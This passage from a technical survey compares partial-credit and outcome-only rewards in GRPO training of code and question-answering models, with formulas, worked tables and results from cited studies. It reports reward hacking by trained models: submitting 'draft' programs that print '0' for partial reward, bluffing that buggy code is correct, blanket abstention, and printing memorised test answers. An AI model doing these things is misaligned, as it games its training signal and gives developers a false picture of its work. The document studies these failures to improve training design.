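Partial credit causes no such stall when the inner product of the two solutions' feature vectors is larger than the partial solution's squared length but smaller than the full solution's. The time to reach the full solution again grows at most in proportion to $\pi_0^{-1}$. If the similarity is high enough, *withholding* partial credit prevents success, because the partial solution then has a negative advantage, and lowering its probability also lowers the full solution's.

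For code, this suggests that rewarding two programs with the same pass rate can have different effects. One program might use the right algorithm and fail only on an empty input. Rewarding it presumably makes a correct program more likely too, because the two share nearly all their text. The simple program from the ten-test problem uses the wrong method for large inputs and shares much less with the fast algorithm. A pass rate of 0.8 doesn't distinguish between these programs. Inner products would distinguish them in the simplified model, but they have no fixed counterpart in a neural network, whose internal features change during training.

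### The same effect in a GRPO group

With sampled rollouts, the probability factor appears as a count of attempts. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at the ten-test problem. Eight use the simple method and pass eight tests each. The other eight try the fast algorithm. One of these works and passes all ten tests, while seven contain a bug and pass two tests each. Under pass-rate reward, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.31.

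| Rollouts | Pass rate | Advantage with pass-rate reward | Advantage with outcome-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 full solution | 1.0 | +1.44 | +3.87 |
| 8 simple programs | 0.8 | +0.80 | −0.26 |
| 7 buggy fast programs | 0.2 | −1.12 | −0.26 |

With pass-rate reward, the full solution has the highest advantage of any single rollout, but the eight simple programs have a combined advantage of about 6.4, more than four times that of the full solution. Outcome-only reward reinforces only the full solution and discourages both the simple programs and the buggy ones.

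The difference is larger still for the choice of method. All eight attempts at the fast algorithm may begin with similar tokens, such as a comment naming the algorithm, and GRPO gives each token the advantage of its whole rollout. If the programs are of equal length, those shared tokens receive a total of 1.44 − 7 × 1.12, or about −6.4, under pass-rate reward and about +2.1 under outcome-only reward. One success in eight is therefore enough for outcome-only reward to favour the fast algorithm, whereas pass-rate reward would suppress it. Part of this difference arises because pass-rate reward itself ranks the fast attempts lower, with an average of only 0.3 compared with 0.8 for the simple ones.

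Sida Li, Yuanxin Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaC-GRPO* that a lone success in a group of $G$ rollouts gets a large advantage, $\sqrt{G-1}$, and that the update may reinforce a success the model can't reliably reproduce. A program that passed by luck gets the same +3.87 as one that passed because its algorithm was right.

GRPO also limits when partial credit can do this damage, because dividing by the standard deviation gives both rewards the same advantages in a group that contains only simple programs and full solutions. The advantages differ only while some rollouts score below the simple program. This limit helps only if the full solution still appears once those worse rollouts are gone. In the example with 801 outputs, however, the full solution starts at one in a thousand and becomes rarer as the partial solution becomes more common. Even at the start, about 98% of groups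 of sixteen contain no full solution. In any of those groups that also contains a bad output, partial credit reinforces the partial solution, while outcome-only reward leaves the policy unchanged.

### Two constraints in one response

Shang and colleagues tested the prediction on language models with IFBench, a set of instructions that a program can check. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each. One reward gave a response 0.5 for each constraint it satisfied, while the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO, using 96 rollouts per prompt.

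One pair combined an easy constraint with a hard one. The response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The model learned only the verb rule with partial credit, but could learn both rules with all-or-nothing reward. The second pair required exactly 13 numbers and each word on a new line. The model satisfied these two constraints about equally often before training, and both rewards worked well.

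The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, with different constraints. For Llama, the lopsided pair required at least five pronouns and the last word of each sentence repeated as the first word of the next. The result is therefore less likely to depend on a peculiarity of Qwen or of the alphabet rule.

All-or-nothing reward was unreliable, however. In the Qwen experiment, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even with the same random seed, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable and a few early successes could decide the run. A developer would have had to choose between partial credit, which reliably produced half the task, and all-or-nothing reward, which had a roughly even chance of producing all of it or none.

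The large groups probably helped all-or-nothing reward too. If a model satisfies both constraints once in a hundred attempts, a group of 96 contains at least one success about 62% of the time, compared with 15% for a group of sixteen. All-or-nothing reward might therefore do worse with smaller groups. The experiment stopped after 1,000 training steps, when success rates had levelled off. Learning had stalled under partial credit by then, but the model might still have learned the alphabet rule with more training.

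*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in models trained on several rewards at once, such as correct answers and short responses. When one objective was much easier than the others, the model often concentrated on it regardless of the weights. Rewarding the easier objective only after the harder one had reached a threshold improved the harder objective more than a larger weight did. For the first IFBench pair, this would mean rewarding the opening verb only in responses that follow the alphabet rule. The model would no longer be drawn to responses that merely start with a verb, but if it almost never followed the alphabet rule, it would again have almost no reward to learn from.

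The evidence from Sudoku is weaker. *AdaC-GRPO* reports, without figures, that rewarding partly correct grids reinforced answers that satisfied local constraints but broke global ones. The method it adopts rewards the grid only if it is fully correct, adds a small bonus for formatting, and selects puzzles of suitable difficulty. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 58.6% of test puzzles with this method, compared with 42.7% with ordinary GRPO. The gain supports selecting puzzles by difficulty as another way to get enough successes, but it is little evidence of how much harm the partial reward did.

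Results in an appendix by Shang and colleagues go against the simple version of their advice. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on two more lopsided pairs of constraints. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required the response to start with a verb and to count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. Partial credit taught both constraints quickly in each pair, even though the model initially satisfied one much more often than the other. All-or-nothing reward also worked for one pair but failed for the other. Such failures often occurred when the model almost never satisfied both constraints before training.

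A large difference in starting rates is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict a stall. The similarity between partial and full solutions could explain some of the exceptions, since learning one constraint might make the other easier or harder to satisfy. The stall's frequency is unknown, because Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported those they considered representative.

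## The view that the reward pays too much for partial work

A model can settle on partial solutions even if nothing slows its learning. When its attempts at a full solution usually fail, a reliable partial solution may receive a higher reward on average, and an algorithm that maximises average reward will then favour it. On this view, the developer has set the scores badly and should change them.

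### The break-even rule

Suppose the model can either write a safe program that always scores $c$ or make an ambitious attempt. The attempt scores 1 with probability $p$ and $b$ if it fails, so its average score is $p + (1-p)b$. This is more than $c$ when

$$p > \frac{c-b}{1-b}$$

In the ten-test problem, the simple program scores 0.8 and a failed attempt at the fast algorithm scores 0.2, so attempting the fast algorithm gives a higher average score only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. At a 70% success rate, the attempt averages 0.76, and training should favour the simple program, which never solves the problem. Squaring every score turns 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.2 into 0.04, which lowers the threshold to 62.5%. Under outcome-only reward, $c$ and $b$ are both zero, so any chance of success is enough to give the attempt the higher average.

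Always writing the correct program is still the best policy in all three cases. The reward gives too much weight to partial work only relative to the policies the model can currently reach, which often fail when they attempt a full solution.

The threshold depends on where the safe score lies between the scores for failure and success, so adding a bonus that every program receives doesn't change it. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a reward of 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for also running without an error and 0.6 for also printing anything, and divides the remaining 0.4 among the tests. The simple program would score 0.92 and a fast program that passes two tests would score 0.68, which gives the same threshold of 75%. If failed attempts crash instead, they score 0.2 and the threshold rises to 90%. The threshold falls when failed attempts score higher. If the buggy fast programs passed seven tests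 each, it would be one in three.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that GRPO follows this comparison when it subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the policy makes an ambitious attempt with probability $h$, a group of $n$ rollouts pushes it towards attempting by an expected amount of

$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,\big[p + (1-p)b - c\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the difference between the two average scores. The factor $h(1-h)$ shrinks when either choice becomes rare, so a policy that has almost stopped attempting recovers slowly even if attempts now have the higher average score.

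GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which moves the threshold. In a group of two, the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however far apart their scores are. The fast algorithm therefore gains whenever it succeeds more than half the time, and squaring the scores makes no difference. As groups get larger, the standard deviation varies less between groups, and the threshold approaches the one in the formula.

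### Bluffing and abstaining

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on tasks where a safe answer other than a partly correct program earns its reward in the same way. In one task, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. Calling it correct earns a fixed reward without any check. Calling it buggy earns a reward only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. When the function is buggy, the model can therefore bluff by calling it correct or attempt to find a failing input. Attempting has the higher expected reward when the reward for success multiplied by the probability of success, $p$, is more than the reward for bluffing.

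They measured $p$ before training and varied the rewards in seven set-ups, which covered logic puzzles, two code models and school mathematics. The ratio of the average reward for attempting to the reward for bluffing predicted the results well. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, and no run with a ratio above 1 did.

The exceptions were runs with a ratio slightly below 1, where the model could improve fast enough to make attempting worthwhile. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's average reward rose as the attempts got better. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker first drifted towards bluffing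 and then recovered, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The break-even rule therefore has to use the current success rate, and a reward for partial work that looks slightly too high at the start may be harmless.

A very large reward for the ambitious answer caused a different problem. When the ratio was 3, both code models called about half of the *correct* functions buggy. Raising the reward for full solutions can't cause quite this error, since a program that passes every test is what the developer wants. But the result shows that changing the weights can hurt performance on problems where the model was already doing well.

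Question answering is another test of this view, with "I don't know" as the safe answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward at 50% accuracy, as *TIAR* (2026) also derives. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. Before training and without the option to abstain, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 67.5% correctly.

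| Reward for abstaining | Break-even accuracy | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite switched to abstaining when the break-even accuracy rose above its own accuracy. Qwen changed more gradually, probably because its accuracy varies between questions and it abstained on the harder ones. When it abstained on 41% of questions, it got about 82% of the rest right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

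One of Jha and colleagues' other experiments doesn't fit this view. They first fine-tuned Granite to abstain on questions it had got wrong, then trained it with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, which made abstaining the better choice whenever its chance of being right was below 55%. Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it answered, yet it abstained on only 5%. Knowing which response has the higher expected reward isn't enough to predict what a model will do after limited training.

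### Programs submitted as drafts

The clearest example from programming uses a partial reward much smaller than 0.8. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code in less common languages such as Lua and Fortran. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 1 for a Lua program that passed every test and 0.2 for one that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. The model often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0". During training, the average reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full solutions.

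A draft always gets a reward of 0.2. A real attempt also gets 0.2 if it runs but gives the wrong output, so it does worse than a draft only when it crashes or times out. If a share $p$ of real attempts solve the problem and a share $k$ crash or time out, the average reward for a real attempt is $p + 0.2(1-p-k)$, which is less than 0.2 when $k$ is more than four times $p$. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 11% of the Lua problems in a version of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems. At that success rate, drafts would get a higher average reward if over 44% of real attempts crashed or timed out. On a problem that the model never solves, drafts get the higher average if even one real attempt crashes or times out.

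| Training reward | LiveCodeBench (Lua) | Held-out Codeforces problems (Lua) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.57% | 13.33% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.16% | 15.62% |

All three models did better on LiveCodeBench than the untrained one, so partial credit slowed progress towards full solutions but didn't stop it. The LiveCodeBench gap may be partly due to chance, since two more outcome-only runs with the same settings scored 19.87% and 21.58%. The gap is much larger on the problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report no repeat runs for it.

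They settled on outcome-only reward, which worked even when successes were rare. Before this training, Qwen3-4B wrote a correct Fortran program in 0.09% of attempts at the training problems. With groups of 32 and some advice on Fortran in the prompt, training still raised its LiveCodeBench score in that language from about 0% to 15%. Learning probably started with a few easier problems that the model solved more often than the 0.09% average.

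### Making the last tests worth more

Other developers keep partial credit but give less of it for the easy part. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a problem's tests in order and sets the reward to the square of the fraction the program passes before its first failure. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 to the reward and passing the last adds 0.19. A program that fails the third test gets no credit for passing the fourth, so the reward also depends on the order of the tests.

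They compared this reward with two alternatives while training a version of Qwen3-4B to solve competition problems and to revise its own earlier programs.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| Outcome-only | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Share of tests before the first failure | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| The same share, squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

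Squaring the reward added about two points, as the break-even rule would suggest. But the unsquared reward had already beaten outcome-only reward by at least four points, so giving partial credit helped more than squaring it did. One possible reason is that Fu and colleagues used groups of only eight rollouts. Such small groups would often contain no full solution, leaving outcome-only reward with nothing to reinforce.

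*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks at the weights of individual tests. Most problems have many tests that nearly every program passes and few that distinguish a good algorithm from a poor one. For 53% of the problems in one training set, more than nine tenths of the tests were easy, meaning that Qwen3-8B's programs passed each of them over 80% of the time. A program can then score above average by passing a few more easy tests, without progress on the hard ones.

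Giving hard tests more weight may not be enough if the easy ones greatly outnumber them. In Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, the weight of test $j$ therefore depends on both its difficulty and how many similar tests there are:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, $\hat N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests have about the same pass share, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. In their example, 95% of programs pass each of 100 easy tests, and 20% pass each of 10 hard ones.

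| Reward | 90 easy tests and no hard ones | 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| Weighted by difficulty and number | 0.135 | 0.41 |

Only the last reward gives a higher score to the program that passes some hard tests. VeRPO also adds a separate reward for passing the whole suite and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

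In the earlier group for the ten-test problem, eight programs used the simple algorithm and eight tried the fast one, one correctly and seven with bugs. If the buggy programs all pass the same two easy tests, VeRPO's test weights lower the break-even success rate from 75% to about 27%, and the reward for passing the whole suite lowers it to about 15%. The fast algorithm succeeds in only 12.5% of its attempts, so even this reward would discourage it slightly.

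Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several versions of the reward. The model had up to four attempts at each problem and received test results between attempts. When trained with ordinary GRPO and an outcome-only reward, it solved 31.61% of a set of Codeforces problems.

| Partial credit | On its own | With a reward for passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.68% |
| Pass rate | 29.41% | 35.75% |
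| Weighted by difficulty only | 35.23% | 35.11% |
| Weighted by difficulty and number | 37.62% | 40.44% |

Plain pass rate did worse than outcome-only reward, and both remedies suggested by the break-even rule, a bonus for full solutions and less weight on easy tests, reversed this. About three points of VeRPO's nearly nine-point lead over ordinary GRPO came from changes to the algorithm other than partial credit. The bonus didn't help when tests were weighted by difficulty only. This may be because those weights can add up to more than ten points on a problem with a hundred tests, while solving it adds at most one. VeRPO's correction for the number of tests also shrinks the total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of a better balance between tests from that of a relatively larger bonus. VeRPO's advantage was smaller when the model had only one attempt per problem, averaging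 1.26 points across six benchmarks.

*MiMo* (2025), the report on Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter model, describes rewards modelled on the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for subtasks. The developers ran several models on each problem and sorted the tests into difficulty levels by how often the models' programs passed them. The soft scheme gives each level a fixed number of points and divides them equally among its tests. Under the strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier ones.

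Suppose the eight easy tests in the ten-test problem are worth half a point together and the two hard ones the other half. The simple program scores 0.5 under either the soft or the strict scheme. A buggy fast program that passes two easy tests scores 0.125 under the soft scheme and nothing under the strict one. To match the simple program's score on average, attempts at the fast program must therefore succeed about 43% of the time with soft scoring and 50% with strict scoring. Strict scoring makes the ambitious attempt less attractive here because it lowers the score of failed attempts but not of the simple program. Difficulty weights also don't reliably help, since a version that Li and colleagues based on MiMo's did no better than outcome-only reward.

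### Stalls that remain after reweighting

Modest changes to the weight of partial credit may be too small to matter. Suppose the fast algorithm works one time in eight and the reward is the pass rate raised to a power. Attempting the fast algorithm then earns more reward on average than settling for partial credit only if the power is about ten or higher. At the tenth power, a program that passes half the tests earns about 0.001, close to the zero it would earn under outcome-only reward.

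GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of changing the scores. If a group has only two different scores, as with two simple programs and two buggy ones, squaring the scores makes no difference as long as their order stays the same. VeRPO avoids this by leaving out the division, but no set of positive test weights can favour the buggy program if the simple one passes all the same tests and more.

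Reweighting also has no effect once the policy has stopped varying. *KARL* (2026) describes models that earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and that often learned early in training to abstain on every question. This scale favored abstaining because most of the groups from which the models learned when to abstain contained only wrong answers and abstentions. But once every rollout abstains, all the scores in a group are equal, and lowering the reward for abstaining would lower them all equally.

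Some stalls occur even when the full solution earns more on average than partial work. In the softmax example with 801 outputs, the full solution always earns 1, which is more than any partial score below 1, yet it loses probability at first. Reweighting can prevent this only by bringing the partial score close to or below the policy's current average reward, which is a much stricter condition than making the full solution earn at least as much on average as partial work.

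Shang and colleagues' experiment with the opening verb and the alphabet rule is a similar case. The model could have kept the opening verb and tried the alphabet rule without losing any reward if it failed, so the break-even success rate for trying was zero. Yet under partial credit it learned only the verb. Cutting the reward for the verb from 0.5 to 0.1 would not have changed GRPO's advantages in any group where some responses began with a verb and none followed the alphabet rule.

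## The view that partial scores measure the wrong thing

Reducing the reward for partial solutions usually doesn't change how failed programs rank. A program that passes eight tests still scores higher than one that passes two. Li and colleagues argue that this ranking is often wrong. The pass rate counts the tests a program passes, but training needs a measure of how much of the program would have to change for it to pass them all. In the ten-test problem, the simple program needs a new algorithm, while the buggy fast one may need only one corrected line. If such cases are common, partial credit gives the model plenty of feedback but little information about how to reach a full solution.

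### Identical runs with different rewards

Li and colleagues trained two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (their main one) and Qwen3-4B, and one non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training set had 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, which is drawn from the coding-practice site LeetCode. The test set had 403 newer problems from the same sources. At each of 768 steps, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, so each problem came up about 14 times. They used each batch for only one update and didn't penalize the model for drifting from its original version. The runs in each pair differed only in the reward.

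| Model and algorithm | pass@1, outcome-only | pass@1, pass-rate | pass@16, outcome-only | pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the main model improved faster at first under pass-rate reward than under outcome-only reward, but the two runs finished with almost the same pass@1. Only Qwen3-4B showed a clear final difference, scoring higher with outcome-only reward. In all four comparisons, final pass@16 was about two points lower with pass-rate reward.

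A gap of two points is only a few problems. In the main comparison, the model trained on outcomes solved 231 test problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the model trained on pass rates solved 224. The first solved 15 problems that the second missed, and the second solved eight that the first missed. If each of those 23 problems were equally likely to go to either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. The agreement between all four comparisons is more persuasive, though they share the same test problems and two of them start from the same model.

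The training problems test more directly whether partial credit helps a model solve hard problems. The partial-credit and outcome-only versions of the main model agreed on 97% of the training problems. Both versions solved 2,650, and they differed on only 97, of which one version solved 52 and the other 45. Neither solved the remaining 774, which are the kind of problem for which developers add partial credit.

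Li and colleagues also checked whether easy tests were the cause. They ran programs from three models on each problem, sorted its tests into easy, medium and hard, and gave the hard ones more weight. The main model finished at 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, no better than with the plain pass rate. They based this scheme on the one in *MiMo*, but its full details aren't public, so their version may differ. A run that began with pass-rate reward and later switched to outcome-only reward had no clear advantage either.

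Apart from the loss on Codeforces problems, Wang and colleagues found much the same. On four other benchmarks, models trained with pass-rate reward scored within 1.5 points of those trained with outcome-only reward, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. They also noticed that tests of medium difficulty became easy as training went on. This could explain why an early lead fades, since the model would have less and less left to learn from the pass rate.

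None of these models plateaued while its outcome-trained counterpart kept improving. The results are therefore good evidence that partial credit often adds little, but much weaker evidence that it causes a plateau.

### Measuring the effect of one update

To find out why the extra feedback didn't help, Li and colleagues tested whether learning from failures makes a correct program more likely. They took an early checkpoint from a GRPO run with pass-rate reward and looked at problems where all 16 rollouts had failed. For each problem, they sampled solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and kept the problem if at least one solution passed every test. This left 392 problems, each with a known correct program $y_{\text{full}}$ that the model in training never saw.

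They then made one small update from the failed group, using the ordinary GRPO advantages:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The result of the probe is the change in the log-probability of the correct program:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)$$

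For a small enough step, this is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) \big\rangle$$

The inner product is positive if reinforcing the failed program $y_i$ also reinforces the correct one. It plays the same role as the inner product of two feature vectors in Shang and colleagues' simplified policy, but applies to a real network at one point in training. If the pass rate were a good guide, programs with large positive inner products would tend to have positive advantages, and $\Delta$ would be clearly above zero.

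$\Delta$ clustered tightly around zero. For comparison, Li and colleagues added a reworded copy of the correct program to a group and gave it a reward of 1. The update then made the correct program noticeably more likely under either reward. This is unsurprising, since the added program was almost the same as the one they were measuring, but it shows that the probe can detect a useful update.

For 20 randomly chosen problems, they next repeated the update with one failed program at a time. In many groups, some programs raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled out in the full update.

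Under outcome-only reward, $\Delta$ would be exactly zero for these groups. The probe therefore suggests that partial credit is about as useful for them as no feedback, which fits the nearly equal pass@1 scores but doesn't explain why pass@16 was lower.

One update at one early checkpoint is also much less than a full training run, and hundreds of small updates could still bring the model to a point where it finds full solutions by itself. Such a test can also be badly misleading in the other direction, making a harmful reward look helpful. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a strongly weighted reward for individual steps in mathematics. The part of the update that came from the step scores stayed almost perfectly aligned with an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy, yet accuracy fell from 25% to 12%.

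The probe also tracks only one correct program per problem, written by a different model. An update could make another correct solution more likely without changing the likelihood of this one.

### Fixable programs and wrong approaches

Li and colleagues then asked what kinds of failure the pass rate was rewarding. They used DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program in the 392 groups with the correct one and label why it failed. They counted a failed program as helpful if it was close to the correct one and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic or on quirks of the tests, or was too slow.

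Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both helpful and harmful programs. In 116 of these, or 36.5%, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than any helpful one. In the other 63.5%, the best helpful program did at least as well, so the pass rate has some value as a guide, but a model following it will regularly learn from the wrong example.

Their main illustration is the matrix-product task, which replaces each entry in a grid with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), for example, becomes one with rows (24, 12) and (8, 6). The program that divides the product of the whole grid by each entry passed 84% of the tests before timing out. Its arithmetic is correct if no entry is zero, but the product of 100,000 nine-digit numbers is more than 800,000 digits long, and the program has to divide it 100,000 times.

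Another program took the remainder after every multiplication, which keeps the numbers small, but it contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. The correct method also has to keep remainders. For each position, it can keep two running products, one of the entries before it and one of the entries after it. It can't divide at the end instead, because division modulo 12345 doesn't work for entries that share a factor with 12345, such as multiples of 3 or 5. Pass-rate reward can favour the program with the enormous integers over the one that keeps remainders, and so make the model less likely to use a step that the correct method requires.

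This example also shows how much depends on the labels. The slow program has only one fault too, and programmers could reasonably disagree about which of the two is closer to a solution. The judge also compared each program with a single reference, so a program one bug away from a different correct algorithm could count as harmful.

In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. Training on such a group pushes the policy towards the wrong approach and away from the fixable one. The 57.4% figure is based on the judge's labels and the signs of the advantages, not on measured changes in log-probability. A group counts even if only one program of each kind among its sixteen has an advantage with the wrong sign.

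The figure also depends on the judge. Li and colleagues repeated the labelling with seven other combinations of judge and instructions, using GPT-5.4 as the second judge, and the share of groups with such a conflict fell to between 21.5% and 41.9%. The share in which a harmful program scored best varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4%. The claim that the wrong program often has the highest pass rate is therefore better supported than the claim that most groups contain a conflict.

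Conflicts of this kind also arise without partial credit. *DaGRPO* (2025) points out that when two similar rollouts have advantages of opposite sign and similar size, their effects on the text they share nearly cancel. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that even under binary reward, penalising wrong answers can hold back correct ones in the same group, often when the wrong answers are nearly correct. Outcome-only reward discourages a program with one small bug as strongly as a hopeless one. Unlike partial credit, however, it discourages them only when the group also contains a full solution, which has a large advantage that pushes the other way.

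### Studies in which partial credit did better

Several studies have found the opposite of Li and colleagues' result. In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. It scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench with pass-rate reward and 59.2% with all-or-nothing reward. But they stopped this comparison after 100 steps. Pass-rate reward was also ahead early in the 768-step training of Li and colleagues' main model, so the two results may describe different stages of training.

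The most convincing result comes from a larger model. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the pass rate otherwise. They compared this reward with a binary one on three versions of the training tests.

| Training tests | LiveCodeBench, binary reward | LiveCodeBench, with partial credit |
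|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 65.41% | 66.30% |
| New tests | 67.84% | 68.39% |
| New tests without a check for invalid inputs | 66.02% | 67.21% |

Under the break-even rule, this reward favors ambitious attempts even if they rarely succeed. In the ten-test problem, the simple program would earn 0.08 and the buggy fast one 0.02, so trying the fast algorithm earns a higher reward on average if it succeeds more than about 6% of the time. But in a group with no full solution, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the gap between 0.08 and 0.02 to its usual size. Partial credit helped even though the update still used the same wrong ranking in such groups.

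Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in some of the tests. After filtering, they inspected the remaining tests by hand and found that about 10% were still invalid. One faulty test is enough to make a correct program fail, and binary reward then treats it like any other failure. But a correct program that passes 39 of 40 tests still has the best pass rate in its group, so the partial score can be the better measure of correctness when the tests contain errors. Consistent with this, partial credit added the most when there was no check for invalid inputs. Li and colleagues had less to gain from partial credit in this way, at least on the LeetCode problems, whose tests had been confirmed using known solutions.

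*X-Coder* (2026), which also uses the share of tests passed as its reward, makes the same argument about a training set where 5.27% of test labels were wrong. It also reports that 60 of 700 programs by the trained model used a trick such as printing memorised answers to the sample inputs, and that 59 of those 60 failed every hidden test. Such programs would receive little reward from a pass rate based on varied tests. A slow but otherwise correct program is a more serious problem because it can receive a high reward.

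Group size may also matter. Su and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues sampled only eight programs per problem, while Wang and colleagues sampled ten and Li and colleagues sixteen. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 43% of groups of eight contain no full solution, compared with 19% of groups of sixteen. The link between small groups and gains from partial credit is only a pattern across studies that differ in many other ways. Group size also explains Zhang and colleagues' gain less well, since they kept only problems their model already solved fairly often.

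The case for partial credit looks stronger for agents that act over many turns. In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), a partial reward applied equally to every turn beat binary reward by 5.2 points on the official measure of success, and binary reward left the model worse than before training in four of five runs. A version with only three reward levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the advantage on the study's finer-grained score. *Coverage, Not Targeting* explains that any usable gradient helps when every rollout would otherwise fail, which is hard to reconcile with an update that cancels itself out.

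*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) gave half credit for repairs that ran but didn't fully fix the fault. When training continued without this middle level, the share of repairs that compiled fell from 87.75% to 84.25%, and the share that were also correct fell from 48.0% to 47.5%. Here the partial score may rank failures more reliably than a pass rate, because every correct repair must compile.

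These results limit how far Li and colleagues' conclusion extends. Their study covered contest-style Python problems, models of at most 7 billion parameters, and algorithms without a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward. They also used the same training settings for every reward, and tuning the settings for each one might have favoured one reward over the others. Even for short programs, the best reward may depend on the problems. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that on hard training problems, where few programs ran successfully, the most effective single reward came from analysing the code without running it.

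If the score is the problem, one remedy is better tests. Zhang and colleagues collected programs that passed some tests but not all, and asked a language model for new tests that those programs would fail. They then grouped the tests by which programs failed them and drew from every group, so that near-identical tests wouldn't dominate the selection. With binary reward throughout, the new tests raised the LiveCodeBench score by 2.4 points, at least twice as much as partial credit added in any of their comparisons. Better tests wouldn't necessarily correct the ranking in the matrix task, though, because a program that fails only for being slow can pass every test that isn't about speed.

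## The proposal to reward progress instead of correct steps

If the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to working, a developer could score the intermediate steps instead. Process reward models do this for the reasoning steps in a mathematical solution, and the simplest scheme gives a point for each correct step. But a step can be correct without bringing the model any closer to the answer. Several researchers therefore propose rewarding progress, meaning a rise in the probability of eventually reaching the right answer.

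### Correct steps that lead nowhere

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem. It writes three correct steps. The first restates the question, the second finds a substitution that simplifies the problem, and the third expands an expression that was easier to handle in factored form.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward for correctness | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
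| Restates the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds a useful substitution | 0.6 | 1 | +0.3 |
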